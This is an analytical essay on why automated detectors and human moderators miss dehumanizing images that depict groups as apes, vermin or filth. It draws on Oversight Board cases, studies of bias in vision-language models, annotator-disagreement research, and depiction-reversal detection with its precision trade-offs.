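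Chiara Polli's *A multimodal critical perspective on the challenges of automatic detection* (2025) analyses racist memes that portray people as apes or monkeys, taken from Facebook's Hateful Memes dataset and from user-made memes collected by hand. Polli argues that interpreting them takes knowledge of other cultures, an understanding of how the words and picture interact, and pragmatic skill, meaning the ability to work out what someone intends from the context. A picture of a man next to a chimpanzee could be a zoo souvenir, a joke about a hairy friend or a racist attack, and the pixels may be much the same in each case.

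Polli's close reading of examples makes a good case that a viewer needs this knowledge, but it doesn't measure how often detectors lack it.

There is some indirect evidence that models struggle to identify groups from appearance. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) mainly studied stereotyping by image generators, but they also had to check whether the traits they were studying could be seen at all. They asked a generator for two versions of the same scene with contrasting traits, such as a Black sprinter and a White sprinter. Two vision-language models then labelled each picture as showing one trait, the other, or neither.

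| Type of trait | Both versions identified, Qwen3-VL | Both versions identified, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 53% | 44% |
| Race | 35% | 27% |
| Religion | 20% | 15% |
| Nationality | 7% | 4% |

The generator may have caused many of these failures, because it often didn't draw what the researchers requested. They had also selected scenes in which it tended to draw a stereotype, and only 35 of the scenes concerned nationality. But a filter needs to recognise nationality or religion in many vermin pictures, and often neither is visible. Immigration status is even harder to recognise, since a picture needs props such as suitcases or a boat to suggest it.

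Unnamed targets are hardest to detect for classifiers that receive only the finished image, without a request or caption that might name the group. Models that apply a written policy also depend heavily on identifying the target, because they must first determine whether the policy protects that group.

### Missing cultural knowledge

A model may identify the parts of a picture correctly but not know what they mean to the intended audience. *‘Toxic’ memes* (Martinez Pandiani, Tjong Kim Sang and Ceolin, 2025), a survey of 158 studies, lists reliance on tacit shared knowledge among the defining features of memes, along with references to popular culture and deliberately incongruous combinations. People who share that knowledge understand the meme at once, but a model without it, like many human viewers, may see only a badly drawn animal.

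Lack of knowledge is probably becoming less of a reason for detectors to miss famous Western symbols. GPT-5.5 recognised all the Wikimedia originals, and GPT-5 scored relatively high on cultural symbols in *MetaphorVU*.

We know much less about local and recent symbols. Chu and colleagues drew their stereotypes mainly from English-language online communities, and they warn that translating a scene into Chinese doesn't make it a test of Chinese hate. A detector could do well on their benchmark and still fail to recognise a badger's hindquarters as an insult to Winston Churchill. New in-jokes are even harder to detect, because a model can't have learned one that people invented after the training data was collected.

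One response is to write the missing knowledge down. ERCIM News' *From Toxic Memes to Toxic Symbols and Back* (2025) describes work by the survey's researchers on a database that links toxic symbols to how they appear in memes. This could help with a symbol with a fairly stable meaning, such as a number code. It will help less with rats, which have a hateful meaning in some kitchen scenes but not in others.

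A lack of general knowledge is likely to affect guard models with a small language model and a narrow training set the most. It doesn't affect hash matching, because a human moderator has already interpreted the known images it looks for.

### Drawn and cute styles

Detectors might also do worse on cartoons because cartoons look different from their training images, or because people usually draw cute characters for harmless purposes. The evidence for this is suggestive at best.

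On the older benchmark UnsafeBench, detectors did worse on AI-generated hateful pictures than on ones from the web, but the two sets differ in subject and image quality as well as style. In *AnimalFarm*, the three weaker detectors caught fewer hateful cats than hateful pigs, possibly because "thick lips" and "cute animal" overlap in CLIP's maps. But the generators may have drawn both animals in the same style, and the pig's bad reputation could explain the difference just as well.

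To separate these explanations, someone would have to render one hateful scene as a photograph, a newspaper cartoon and a soft children's illustration, changing only the style. Nobody seems to have published such a test. If style matters, it probably matters most for Q16 and the smaller guard models, because GPT-5.5 did about equally well on cats and pigs.

This leaves open how detectors handle the Ghibli-style images of Muslims from India. A gentle style may disarm human viewers, but we can't assume software responds the same way.

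### Bias in the underlying models

CLIP has itself classified photographs of people as animals. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger et al., 2021) describes an audit in which the model labelled 10,000 photographs of faces, choosing from 14 combinations of race and gender, three labels related to crime, and "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan". It chose one of the four non-human labels for 14.4% of Black faces, compared with 0 to 7.6% for the other racial groups.

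The result depends heavily on the labels. The model often put children and teenagers in the non-human or crime categories, but did so far less often once Agarwal and colleagues added the label "child". The result also depends on the model. *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (2022) reports a similar test of a smaller version of CLIP, which put only 0.2% of Black faces in the non-human categories, the same as for White faces. The 14.4% figure therefore applies to one model with one list of labels and should not be quoted as the error rate of CLIP models in general.

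Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues (2024) found the problem again in *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models*. They cropped faces from videos of thousands of volunteers and had several models choose among 1,000 standard object labels, plus "people" and "face". They counted a result as harmful if most of a model's top five labels were primates, pigs or cockroaches. On average, the results were harmful for 72.9% of people with the darkest skin and 21.6% of people with lighter skin.

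Those rates look so high partly because only two of the labels name a person or a face, so at least three of the top five had to be something else. But that can't explain the gap between skin tones. The gap was even wider in relative terms (44.5% against 6.7%) for BLIP-2, a newer model that beats CLIP on standard vision tests. Covering the face with a mask greatly reduced the harmful labels, which led Hazirbas and colleagues to suspect that the models were responding to the mouth and nose.

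More training data doesn't necessarily help either. In *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), a model labelled 18.6% of faces "human being" when trained on 400 million pictures, but only 9.4% when trained on 2 billion. Most of the shift was toward labels such as "criminal", so this is evidence of growing prejudice more than of animal comparisons. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), a study of 131 image-text encoders, also identifies the training data as a predictor of bias.

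This year, Chu and colleagues looked for "thick lips" and "cute animal" in the same version of CLIP that failed the 2021 audit. Its weights haven't changed, so any filter built on it still inherits its associations. No one seems to have published a repeat of the audit on the current commercial models.

This bias could cause detectors to miss hateful pictures, but whether it does is less clear. If an encoder already places Black faces close to apes, then turning a Black person into an ape changes the picture's vector less than it should, which leaves a classifier like Q16 a smaller difference to detect. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that an encoder's bias carries over into the results when people use it to search for pictures, but nobody has shown that it also makes moderation tools miss hateful ones.

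### The missing gorillas

Companies have sometimes dealt with this bias by blocking the labels. In 2015 Google Photos tagged two Black people as gorillas. Google apologized and stopped the app from identifying gorillas at all, according to PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023).

Eight years later, The New York Times tested the app on a collection of 44 images. It found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although the collection included all of them. According to the newspaper's account, excerpted by the AI Incident Database, Apple Photos had the same gap and found a gorilla only when the word appeared in the picture, as on a roll of Gorilla Tape. Amazon Photos returned a range of primates for "gorilla", while Microsoft OneDrive found no animals at all.

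That test is now out of date. *Google Photos adds a quick toggle between AI and classic search* (Mangalam, 2026) reported that by July 2026, people who had opted into Google's Ask Photos could switch between Gemini results and classic search results. Google still blocks some searches. In August, Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) found that neither mode returned results for "cannabis". Nobody seems to have publicly checked since 2023 whether either can find a gorilla.

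The original kind of error still happens. *Dear Apple Photos* (PetaPixel, 2025) describes how the app confused a late grandmother, a Black woman born in Ghana, with a late family dog. One person's experience doesn't show how common such mistakes are, but it helps explain why a company might prefer a blunt block.

If a blocked label prevents the first stage of a describe-then-judge pipeline from outputting "ape", the second stage can't identify what is wrong with the video of the Obamas. A safety measure against one kind of dehumanization would then hinder the detection of another. This is a risk for anyone who builds a filter from ready-made labels, but it isn't a known cause of any particular miss, because there is no evidence that Google or Apple moderates pictures with the software behind its photo search.

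### Dirt and background details

Descriptions can also leave out the setting, which carries most of the meaning in filth framing. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, explain that captioning systems learn to mention only the most salient parts of a picture. In their example, a system describes only a kitchen's wooden cabinets and black appliances. People writing captions for one popular training set were told not to give anyone's proper name or describe what might have happened before or after the scene. Those rules are sensible for captions, but they exclude much of what a moderator would want to know.

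Current models can write far longer descriptions, and a developer can ask them to cover the background, but the descriptions in Chu and colleagues' pipeline still had gaps.

Models that judge the picture directly may have less of a problem, since background regions still supported the hateful verdict in the cat examples. But those backgrounds belonged to a recognisable racist scene, and rubbish and sewage are much weaker clues. Most photographs of people near rubbish are news pictures, charity appeals or ordinary street scenes, so a well-trained detector should learn that dirt alone means very little. It would then need some other sign of contempt, which a careful propagandist can leave out.

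This explanation is only a reasonable guess, because no published test examines filth in pictures separately from other features. Even counting the misses would be difficult, because Meta's rules probably allow some pictures that portray immigrants as dirty, so a filter that passes one may be applying the policy correctly.

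## Do human reviewers do better?

People can be better than software at recognizing dehumanizing pictures, but platforms often don't give their reviewers the instructions or context they need. In two sets of cases on Facebook and Instagram, human reviewers left up comparisons of people to animals that many users had recognized and reported.

### The rats of Knin

In December 2021 a Facebook page that called itself a Croatian news portal posted an edited version of Disney's cartoon *The Pied Piper*. Rats take over a town, a piper leads them away, and the narrator says they "disappeared forever from these lands". The video never mentions Serbs. According to the Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon*, several details still identified them to people who knew the region's history:

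- The town sign reads "Knin" instead of "Hamelin". Knin was the capital of a breakaway Serb territory during Croatia's war of independence.
- The piper comes from Čavoglave, the home village of a singer whose band became known for an anti-Serb war song.
- The rats' favourite song commemorates Momčilo Dujić, a priest who led Serbian forces in the Second World War.
- The piper herds the rats into a tractor. Some Serbs fled on tractors in 1995, when Croatian forces retook Knin.

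The video drew more than 380,000 views. Viewers understood its message and reported it 397 times, including 362 times for hate speech. Yet Croatian-speaking reviewers found no violation about 40 times and never passed the video to Meta's specialist teams. After enough of these decisions, an automated system began rejecting new reports without another review.

Chance is a poor explanation for 40 misses. If each decision had independently had even a 10% chance of finding a violation, all 40 would have missed it only about 1.5% of the time. The reviewers probably had a shared reason, most likely their instructions. To keep decisions consistent, Meta told reviewers to apply the letter of the policy and not to judge intent. The policy banned comparisons to inferior animals, and Meta's internal guidelines specified vermin. But the policy didn't make clear whether the ban covered groups that a post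 only implied. The Oversight Board inferred that reviewers were looking for an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats. Some reviewers may therefore have left the video up even though they understood it.

Meta then changed its position twice. It still considered the video acceptable when the Board shortlisted the case. In late January 2022, after the Board had selected the case for full review, Meta's policy team decided that the video broke the spirit of the hate speech policy but not its letter, and removed it. Later, while drafting its explanation for the Board, Meta concluded that the video had also broken the letter of the policy and that all the earlier reviews were wrong. The Board agreed, and also found that the video broke the rules on violence and incitement, which Meta disputed.

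Meta's policy staff needed two attempts to work out what their rule covered, so it isn't surprising that reviewers got it wrong. A guard model given the same wording might make the same mistake.

### Two posts with monkey emojis

Clearer rules didn't prevent similar mistakes in 2025. By then, Meta's public standard listed the comparison of Black people to apes, and its internal guidance listed the monkey emoji as one way to make that comparison. The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) examines two posts from May 2025 that stayed up anyway.

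In the first, a user in Brazil posted a scene from the film *The Hangover* in which two men argue over who owns a monkey. Added text labelled the men "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid" and mentioned boys becoming prominent in Brazilian football, and the caption was a single monkey emoji. The post puts young Brazilian players, many of whom are Black, in the monkey's place. Someone who didn't know that fans have repeatedly compared Black footballers to monkeys might see only a joke about the transfer market.

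The second was a comment on an Instagram video from Ireland, whose creator condemned teenagers for shouting a racist slur at a Black woman. The commenter looked forward to having "glorious fun" in the street with people represented by monkey emojis.

Meta's automated systems flagged both posts as possible hate but left them up, because a classifier judged the Brazilian post harmless and couldn't confidently identify the language of the Irish comment, which was English. Twelve people reported the Brazilian post and 62 reported the Irish comment, but Meta's systems didn't prioritize either for human review. When users appealed, human reviewers upheld the decisions to leave both up. Meta removed them only in July 2025, after the Oversight Board had selected the cases.

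Meta blamed ambiguous context, incomplete reviews, misapplied guidance on emojis, and problems with language and software. A routing fault had sent the Brazilian post to a reviewer who didn't know Portuguese. Ambiguity is a reasonable excuse for that post, but a weak one for the Irish comment, which appeared directly below a video about racist abuse. Meta had instructed reviewers to consider the original post, so anyone who followed that guidance should have understood the comment.

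Meta has also left up much more obvious material. According to the Oversight Board's *Hateful memes video montage*, in August 2023 a user posted a three-minute video that compared Black people to gorillas and included racial slurs. In the caption, the user predicted that the post would get their page suspended but called it "worth it". Meta removed the video only after the Board raised the case.

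The Board tends to choose difficult or mishandled cases, so its decisions don't show how often reviewers fail. The *AnimalFarm* annotators agreed about such pictures 96.0% of the time, but they had studied the human version of each scene, which Meta's reviewers don't have.

### Meta's enforcement since January 2025

Before January 7, 2025, Meta's systems searched for hateful posts and removed them automatically. They can still detect such posts, but Meta told the Board that removals now depend on reports from users and from outside organizations it calls Trusted Partners. There are exceptions for countries in crisis. Meta's *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025), updated in April 2026, says the company may also search for violations during events such as the World Cup.

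This system is poorly suited to subtle dehumanization. Meta says its classifiers prioritize explicit violations to avoid wrongful removals. That is sensible for an emoji with many innocent uses, but it leaves users and reviewers to catch implied comparisons. Users can report only what they see and understand, and a picture shared among people who enjoy it may never be reported.

Meta has also added large language models to recheck enforcement decisions, mainly on posts that another check has already flagged for removal. A language model in this role could prevent the wrongful removal of a historian's post, but it couldn't catch a hateful picture that the first check had passed. Meta did not use these models in the two emoji cases.

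Meta may be expanding AI's role. In its April update, the company said that more advanced systems would work alongside its classifiers and human reviewers, and would adapt better to code words and changing emoji meanings. The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026) quotes Meta's claim that these systems "consistently perform better" than its existing methods. The improvements it mentions are in detecting scams, celebrity impersonators and sexual solicitation, which are weak evidence that the systems are better at detecting implied insults.

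In some cases no person looks at a reported post. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (September 2026) concerns a fake video in which a Scottish councillor appears to excuse rape by refugees. The councillor and another user both reported the video and appealed when it stayed up, but no human reviewed it at either stage. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that people whose accounts Meta wrongly bans often have no way to appeal except through more AI.

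Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people post each quarter. For 200 billion items, that would allow up to 200 million wrongful removals. Because Meta divides by all posts rather than by removals, the figure doesn't give the precision of its filters. It also doesn't cover hateful posts they miss.

Outside evidence on the effects of the new policy is also limited. *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. Meta denies that its changes led to more antisemitic content, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. A count of comments is also only indirect evidence about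 pictures.

### Whose judgement counts?

Even careful reviewers with plenty of time would disagree about some pictures. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) examines how 637 people judged 1,000 generated images, each shown with its prompt. The researchers recruited similar numbers of people from each of 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. Each person rated about 50 images for how harmful they found them and how harmful they thought others would find them. Participants could also leave comments, and the researchers analysed all 5,372.

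The average ratings differed by ethnicity, on a scale from 0 to 4:

| Annotators | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |

White annotators gave the lowest average ratings on both questions. The gap between their two ratings was also larger than for non-White annotators as a whole. This difference hardly changed when the researchers removed the 200 images that concerned race or nationality, so those images don't seem to explain it.

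The comments suggest why a single "safe" or "unsafe" label can be misleading. Many annotators judged the prompt as well as the picture, although they were instructed to concentrate on the picture. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." People could easily disagree about the kitchen cartoon too, depending on whether they knew its prompt. Annotators also seemed to treat some harms as more important than others. They often gave nudity more weight than stereotypes, perhaps because nudity is easier to identify.

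Wang and colleagues also used a language model to classify the moral concerns in the comments. Comments about purity, which the researchers associate with disgust, came with higher harm ratings and slightly less agreement. The prompts that led to these comments mostly contained words about nudity and sex, so the result may not be evidence that filth framing is especially divisive.

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) measured agreement in the same set of ratings and found it was only 0.24 after correcting for chance. Agreement was low partly because they had deliberately favoured images on which earlier raters were split. The figure is therefore a good guide to disagreement about borderline images, but not about generated images in general.

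The differences between groups were real but modest. If you picked one Black and one White annotator at random, the probability that the Black annotator gave the higher rating was 0.57 for personal harm and 0.53 for harm to others.

Even modest differences can change the outcome for particular images. The researchers compared simulated five-person panels from one ethnic group with panels of everyone else. Among the 450 images in the "bias" category, which covers hate and stereotypes, panels of Black, Latinx or South Asian annotators each flagged between 24 and 28 images that the other panels usually passed. Panels of White annotators usually passed 17 that the others flagged. A company that relied on a few similar reviewers might never learn about these disagreements, because they wouldn't show up in a majority vote.

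Raters trained in safety policy had already labeled the images. Judged against the more diverse group's ratings, they missed a large share of the images in the bias category, as did the guard models LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) reports the same pattern: expert raters passed images that diverse raters flagged for bias. It also reports that experts called some violent images unsafe that the diverse raters called safe.

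The experts were applying a policy, while the diverse raters were reporting how harmful they found an image. An image can seem harmful without breaking any rule, so the disagreement doesn't by itself show that the diverse raters were right and the experts wrong.

Adding one reviewer from each ethnic group wouldn't solve the problem either, because people within a group also disagree. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else. The ratio was 1.12 for Black annotators, so they agreed with one another only slightly more than with other people. It was about 1.4 for Black annotators aged 18 to 27. The researchers also tried to simulate the missing reviewers by telling a small language model to rate images as a person of a given age, gender and ethnicity, but its ratings correlated with those of real people at only about 0.23.

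These studies didn't examine dehumanization, and most of the images probably contained none. But they suggest that detectors trained on majority votes will miss the kinds of things that most of the voters missed.

### Harmless pictures that look hateful

Reviewers also have to recognize hard negatives. Political caricature is probably the most familiar kind. A drawing of a corrupt minister as a rat attacks the minister's conduct. But if the artist adds a religious cap, the drawing may attack everyone who wears one. The clip of the Obamas as apes shows that a picture of politicians isn't always mere satire.

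It can be hard to tell whether a post attacks a politician or a group. In the case of the Scottish councillor, most members of the Oversight Board thought the video was hate speech against refugees. A minority thought it was aimed at the councillor's supposed views and deserved more protection as political speech. The Board's members disagreed even though they had far more time and information than an ordinary reviewer.

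Counter-speech, which criticizes hatred or oppression, often uses harsh language. In an Instagram video, a woman urged other Cuban women to join protests against the government. According to Meta's *Call for Women to Join Political Protest in Cuba*, the caption called men cowardly and compared them to rats and to horses carrying chamber pots. Meta removed the post as hate speech but referred the case to the Oversight Board because the decision was difficult. The Board overturned the removal in *Call for women’s protest in Cuba* (2023), interpreting the post as criticism of men for failing to defend people the government had repressed, not as a claim about men in general.

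Meta removed the Cuban post, which contained an explicit comparison to rats, but left up the Knin video, which only implied one. The Board thought both decisions were wrong. A reviewer or filter that looks only for explicit animal comparisons is liable to make both mistakes.

Posts without an animal comparison can have the same problem. The Oversight Board's *Violence against women* concerns two Instagram posts that condemned violence against women. Meta had removed both as hate speech against men. It admitted that one removal was a mistake but defended the other. The Board overturned both removals and asked for clearer guidance on posts of this kind.

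Museum material is difficult because the picture is hateful and only its presentation is harmless. GPT-5.5 correctly flagged all the Wikimedia originals that Chu and colleagues used, but a filter that examined only the pictures would also flag them if a museum posted them with an explanation. Nobody seems to have published figures on how often platforms wrongly remove such posts.

People may also use a demeaning symbol for themselves, as a joke or to take away its power. The Oversight Board examined the 150 public Facebook and Instagram posts containing the monkey emoji that had drawn the most engagement over a year. In most, the emoji accompanied videos of monkeys, memes or pranks. In discussions of Black people, some users compared them to animals, and others used the emoji to comment on racism. Some users who appeared to be Black used it humorously or for themselves.

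The Board couldn't verify who those users were. An ordinary reviewer usually can't either, and a platform that tried to establish each user's race would create new problems. Reviewers can look at the conversation around a post instead, but they will sometimes guess wrong.

### Should ambiguous pictures stay up?

These mistakes are the starting point of the free-expression argument for leaving ambiguous pictures up. Human rights law protects even "deeply offensive" expression and gives extra protection to political debate. Any restriction should be clear, serve a legitimate purpose and be no harsher than necessary. If experts can't agree on what a picture means, its creator can hardly know in advance whether it breaks a rule.

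Wrongful removals do the most damage where people have few other ways to speak. The Board emphasized this when it announced its Cuban decision, and an opinion article in The Washington Times (2023) supported the decision for the same reason, despite calling the protester's language dehumanizing. The Board has also defended offensive posts in freer countries. Engadget reported that in 2025 the Board upheld Meta's decision to leave up two videos about trans women that users had flagged for hate speech and harassment.

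Platforms also have milder options than removal. The Oversight Board encourages Meta to explore these for ambiguous posts, for example by letting users correct a post themselves. Instagram may already notify users that it has flagged a comment and give them the option to delete it. Such a notice might work for someone who used an emoji carelessly, but it won't deter a committed propagandist.

The main reply is that harm accumulates. One picture of Serbs as rats may do little, but hundreds could make contempt seem normal and discourage Serbs from joining public discussion. In an earlier case about Zwarte Piet, a Dutch character traditionally played in blackface, a majority of the Oversight Board accepted that cumulative harm can justify removing posts that don't directly incite violence or discrimination. The Board applied this reasoning to the Knin video. It didn't expect the video to cause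 imminent harm, which would normally be necessary for a government to ban it. But it argued that a company can set stricter rules than a state, and that labels or warning screens would not have prevented the cumulative effects. Many of its members also thought the video threatened other people's freedom of expression, because some users would feel less safe speaking.

The accumulation argument is plausible, but the Board supports it mainly with its own earlier decisions. It didn't measure how harm builds up over many pictures, and the experiments on dehumanizing language mostly test one exposure and its immediate effect. The argument is also weaker for pictures whose meaning few viewers recognize, because they can't do much to make contempt seem normal.

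For this reason, the Board's recommendation in the Knin case seems a reasonable compromise. The Board asked Meta to state that the ban covers implied references to a group "when the reference would be reasonably understood". Under this rule, a platform could remove a picture if its audience plainly understood the target, and leave it up if the target was unclear. Reviewers could check the comments and reports to see how people had interpreted it. A filter inside an image generator has no such evidence, because it runs before anyone has seen the picture.

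## Can detection be improved at an acceptable rate of false alarms?

Chu and colleagues built a detector that caught 97% of the hateful pictures in their test, compared with 76% for the best ordinary model. But on a real platform, more than nine in ten of its flags could be false alarms. A method that caught slightly fewer hateful pictures would raise far fewer false alarms, but probably still too many for it to remove pictures by itself.

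The three remedies tested were fuller instructions, rewriting the scene with people in it, and extra training. The hateful test pictures came from 52 scenes not used for training.

### Fuller instructions

The easiest remedy is to change only the model's prompt. Chu and colleagues expanded their original definition with descriptions of the forms hateful content can take, and told the model to reason step by step about whether the scene would be hateful if people replaced the characters.

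| Model | Recall before | Recall after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 79.3% | 0.864 | 0.885 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 66.9% | 81.4% | 0.801 | 0.897 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.8% | 62.2% | 0.599 | 0.767 |
| LlavaGuard | 28.8% | 64.4% | 0.447 | 0.779 |

LlavaGuard's recall more than doubled when the researchers changed the definition and the reasoning instructions, which means that much of its earlier weakness came from not checking for dehumanization rather than from poor perception. Its scores imply about 30 false alarms, compared with fewer than ten for each of the commercial models. GPT-5.5 gained little, perhaps because it was already making the comparison with people without being told to. Since the definition and instructions changed together, we can't tell which helped more.

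### Rewriting the animals as people

The second remedy, depiction reversal, is a describe-then-judge pipeline with an extra step in the middle. Gemini 3.1 Flash does all three steps:

1. It describes the picture's layout, actions, clothing, props, background and text, concentrating on the scene rather than the characters' species.
2. It rewrites the description with human figures in place of the animals and keeps the rest.
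3. It judges the rewritten text and explains its verdict.

For example, replacing a rabbit on the block at a slave market with a person makes the scene much harder to mistake for a children's illustration.

The pipeline needs no training. Adding the rewriting step raised its recall to 92.7% and its F1 score to 0.962. Recall varied little by animal, from 91.1% on cats to 94.3% on pigs. Rewriting also cut false alarms from roughly 170 to 3, which is surprising because changes that raise recall usually raise false alarms too. Chu and colleagues don't explain the drop. Perhaps odd clothes are harder for the judge to classify as harmless or as a coded insult when the text describes an animal wearing them rather than a person.

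Some of the pipeline's remaining misses came from gaps in its descriptions, and others from rewritten versions that had lost the hateful meaning.

### Training a small model

For the third remedy, Chu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, an open vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, to do the same reasoning in a single call. Gemini wrote worked examples based on the human annotators' labels and explanations. In each example, Gemini described a picture, replaced the animals with people and judged the result. The small model first learned to imitate these examples.

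Reinforcement learning came next. The model wrote eight answers for each training picture and received a reward for each answer. A correct verdict contributed 0.7 of the maximum reward, and the correct format, a complete checklist and the right target group contributed 0.1 each.

Imitation alone gave a recall of 85.3% and an F1 score of 0.904. Adding reinforcement learning raised these to 97.2% and 0.979, and the scores imply that false alarms fell from about 120 to about 48. The model also caught 96.6% of the hateful Labubu pictures, although its training set contained no Labubu.

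This is an impressive result from 698 hateful training pictures, which came from only 13 scenes. But the hateful pictures all began as racist scenes from 4chan or Wikimedia Commons, while most of the harmless ones began as cheerful or neutral scenes written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. A model could learn to tell these sources apart, and it would then do well on the test scenes because they came from the same sources.

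Specialized detectors also tend to generalize poorly. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested models on memes from six language communities. A detector trained on Spanish memes did well on Italian ones, but performance dropped sharply between distant languages. General models were more reliable. The 4-billion-parameter detector learned from stereotypes that circulate mainly in English, so it may have the same problem.

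### When the animal is the insult

Depiction reversal could fail on vermin framing because it removes the vermin. In the kitchen cartoon, people with suitcases would come in through the back door at night while a man stood by with a broom. A judge reading that description might take them for burglars or relatives arriving unannounced. Similarly, the video of the Obamas would show a smiling couple in a jungle.

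This is an inference that still needs to be tested. The pictures in *AnimalFarm* couldn't reveal the problem, because reversal undoes the substitution that produced them. Reversal is much less suited to pictures that didn't begin as pictures of people, such as those an artist drew with rats from the start. The trained model may share the weakness, since it learned the same three steps.

The sewer cartoon raises a different difficulty because its four men are already human. Only the rats could be converted into people, which would leave the men standing in a sewer with a crowd.

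Reversal could also create false alarms. A picture of a dog on a lead, hens in a cage or an exterminator at work would be horrifying if people replaced the animals. The pipeline has to distinguish animal characters that stand for people from ordinary animals, and pictures of animal characters in everyday scenes hardly test this.

One possible fix is to give the judge both versions and add a question about whether the choice of animal demeans whoever it represents. That would probably catch some of the missed vermin pictures, but it would also cause more false alarms.

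### Ninety-seven per cent recall, seven per cent precision

Suppose one picture in every 1,000 is hateful. If $\pi$ is that share, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

Depiction reversal flagged 3 of 3,650 harmless pictures, a false alarm rate of 0.082%. The trained model's rate, calculated from its recall and F1 score, is about 1.3%. The table applies these rates to a million pictures, 1,000 of them hateful.

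| Method | Hateful pictures caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depiction reversal | 927 | 821 | 53% |
| Trained model | 972 | about 13,100 | 7% |

The trained model has the higher F1 score because nearly half the test pictures were hateful, so its extra catches outweighed its extra false alarms. When hateful pictures are rare, each additional one it catches comes with about 270 additional false alarms. A company could reduce false alarms by requiring a higher score before the model flags a picture, but Chu and colleagues don't report how much this would lower recall.

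The 53% precision figure is uncertain because it is based on only three false positives. The true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.017% to 0.24%, which would put precision between 28% and 85%. Even that range holds only if the test pictures were independent, and many showed the same scene.

The bigger problem is that the harmless pictures were easy to recognize as harmless. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) points out that a false-positive rate depends on how many of the posts counted are ones no moderation system would remove, such as "Happy birthday!" Adding more of these lowers the rate without changing any decision about a difficult post.

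Nobody has measured how often depiction reversal flags hard negatives such as satire and museum displays. If it flagged 5% of them, and hard negatives made up 1% of the harmless pictures, they would add about 500 false alarms per million pictures and lower precision to 41%. If they made up 10%, precision would be 14%. In a collection where every harmless picture was a hard negative, such as a forum for political cartoonists, there would be almost 50,000 false alarms per million pictures and precision would be 1.8%.

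One in 1,000 is a round number, though it has some basis. Facebook estimated that 10 to 11 of every 10,000 views included hate speech in the third quarter of 2020 (Culliford, *Facebook estimates hate speech seen in 1 out of 1000 views*). A year later, it put the figure at about 5 (Rosen, 2021, *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*). These figures count views rather than uploads and cover all hate speech, so subtle dehumanizing pictures are probably much rarer. At one in 10,000, the precision of depiction reversal would fall to about 10%.

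On the other hand, Meta can only count the hate speech it recognizes. The Online Hate Prevention Institute's *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?* notes that Facebook removed 79% less hate speech after January 2025, with little or no effect on its prevalence figure. The Institute concludes that either hardly anyone would have seen the posts Facebook used to remove, or the figure misses much of the hate speech users see.

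### What rate would be acceptable?

Meta's record is a rough yardstick, and it shows that a large platform tolerates about one wrongful removal in every ten. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the share of its removals that were correct at more than 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives averages of around 91% and 92% at the end of the first half of 2026. These figures are Meta's own and cover every kind of violation, many of them far easier to judge than a cartoon.

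To reach 90% precision when one picture in 1,000 is hateful, depiction reversal would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless picture in 9,700, an eighth of its measured rate. Chu and colleagues' test is too small to confirm a rate that low. Even a detector that made no errors in 3,650 pictures might wrongly flag as many as 0.08% of harmless pictures, by the usual 95% standard. Confirming a rate of one in 9,700 would take about 29,000 harmless pictures without an error.

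A platform could save computation by running the small trained model on every picture and applying depiction reversal only to those it flags. At the test's error rates, reversal would process about 14,000 pictures per million. If the platform acted only when both detectors flagged a picture, false alarms could not exceed the 821 that reversal raises alone, and recall would be at least 89.9%, even if the two never missed the same picture. There might be far fewer false alarms, but the small model learned from Gemini's reasoning, so the two detectors may well make the same mistakes.

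### Blocking, warning and referral

Whether a flag should lead to a block depends on its precision and on how bad each kind of mistake is. If $p$ is the precision, $H$ the harm of letting a hateful picture through and $C$ the cost of blocking a harmless one, blocking does more good than harm when

$$\frac{H}{C} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

At 53% precision, blocking is worthwhile if letting a hateful picture through is about as bad as blocking a harmless one. At 7%, letting the hateful picture through has to be more than 13 times as bad, and at 1.8%, more than 50 times. A ratio of 13 may be defensible for a picture about to reach millions of people, but it is hard to defend for one a user made as a private joke.

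The case for automatic blocking is strongest in image generators, where a wrongful block does less harm because nobody loses a published post and the user can ask for something else. But people create more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's image tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). At the test's error rates, depiction reversal would wrongly block about 2.5 million of them every week, and the trained model about 39 million.

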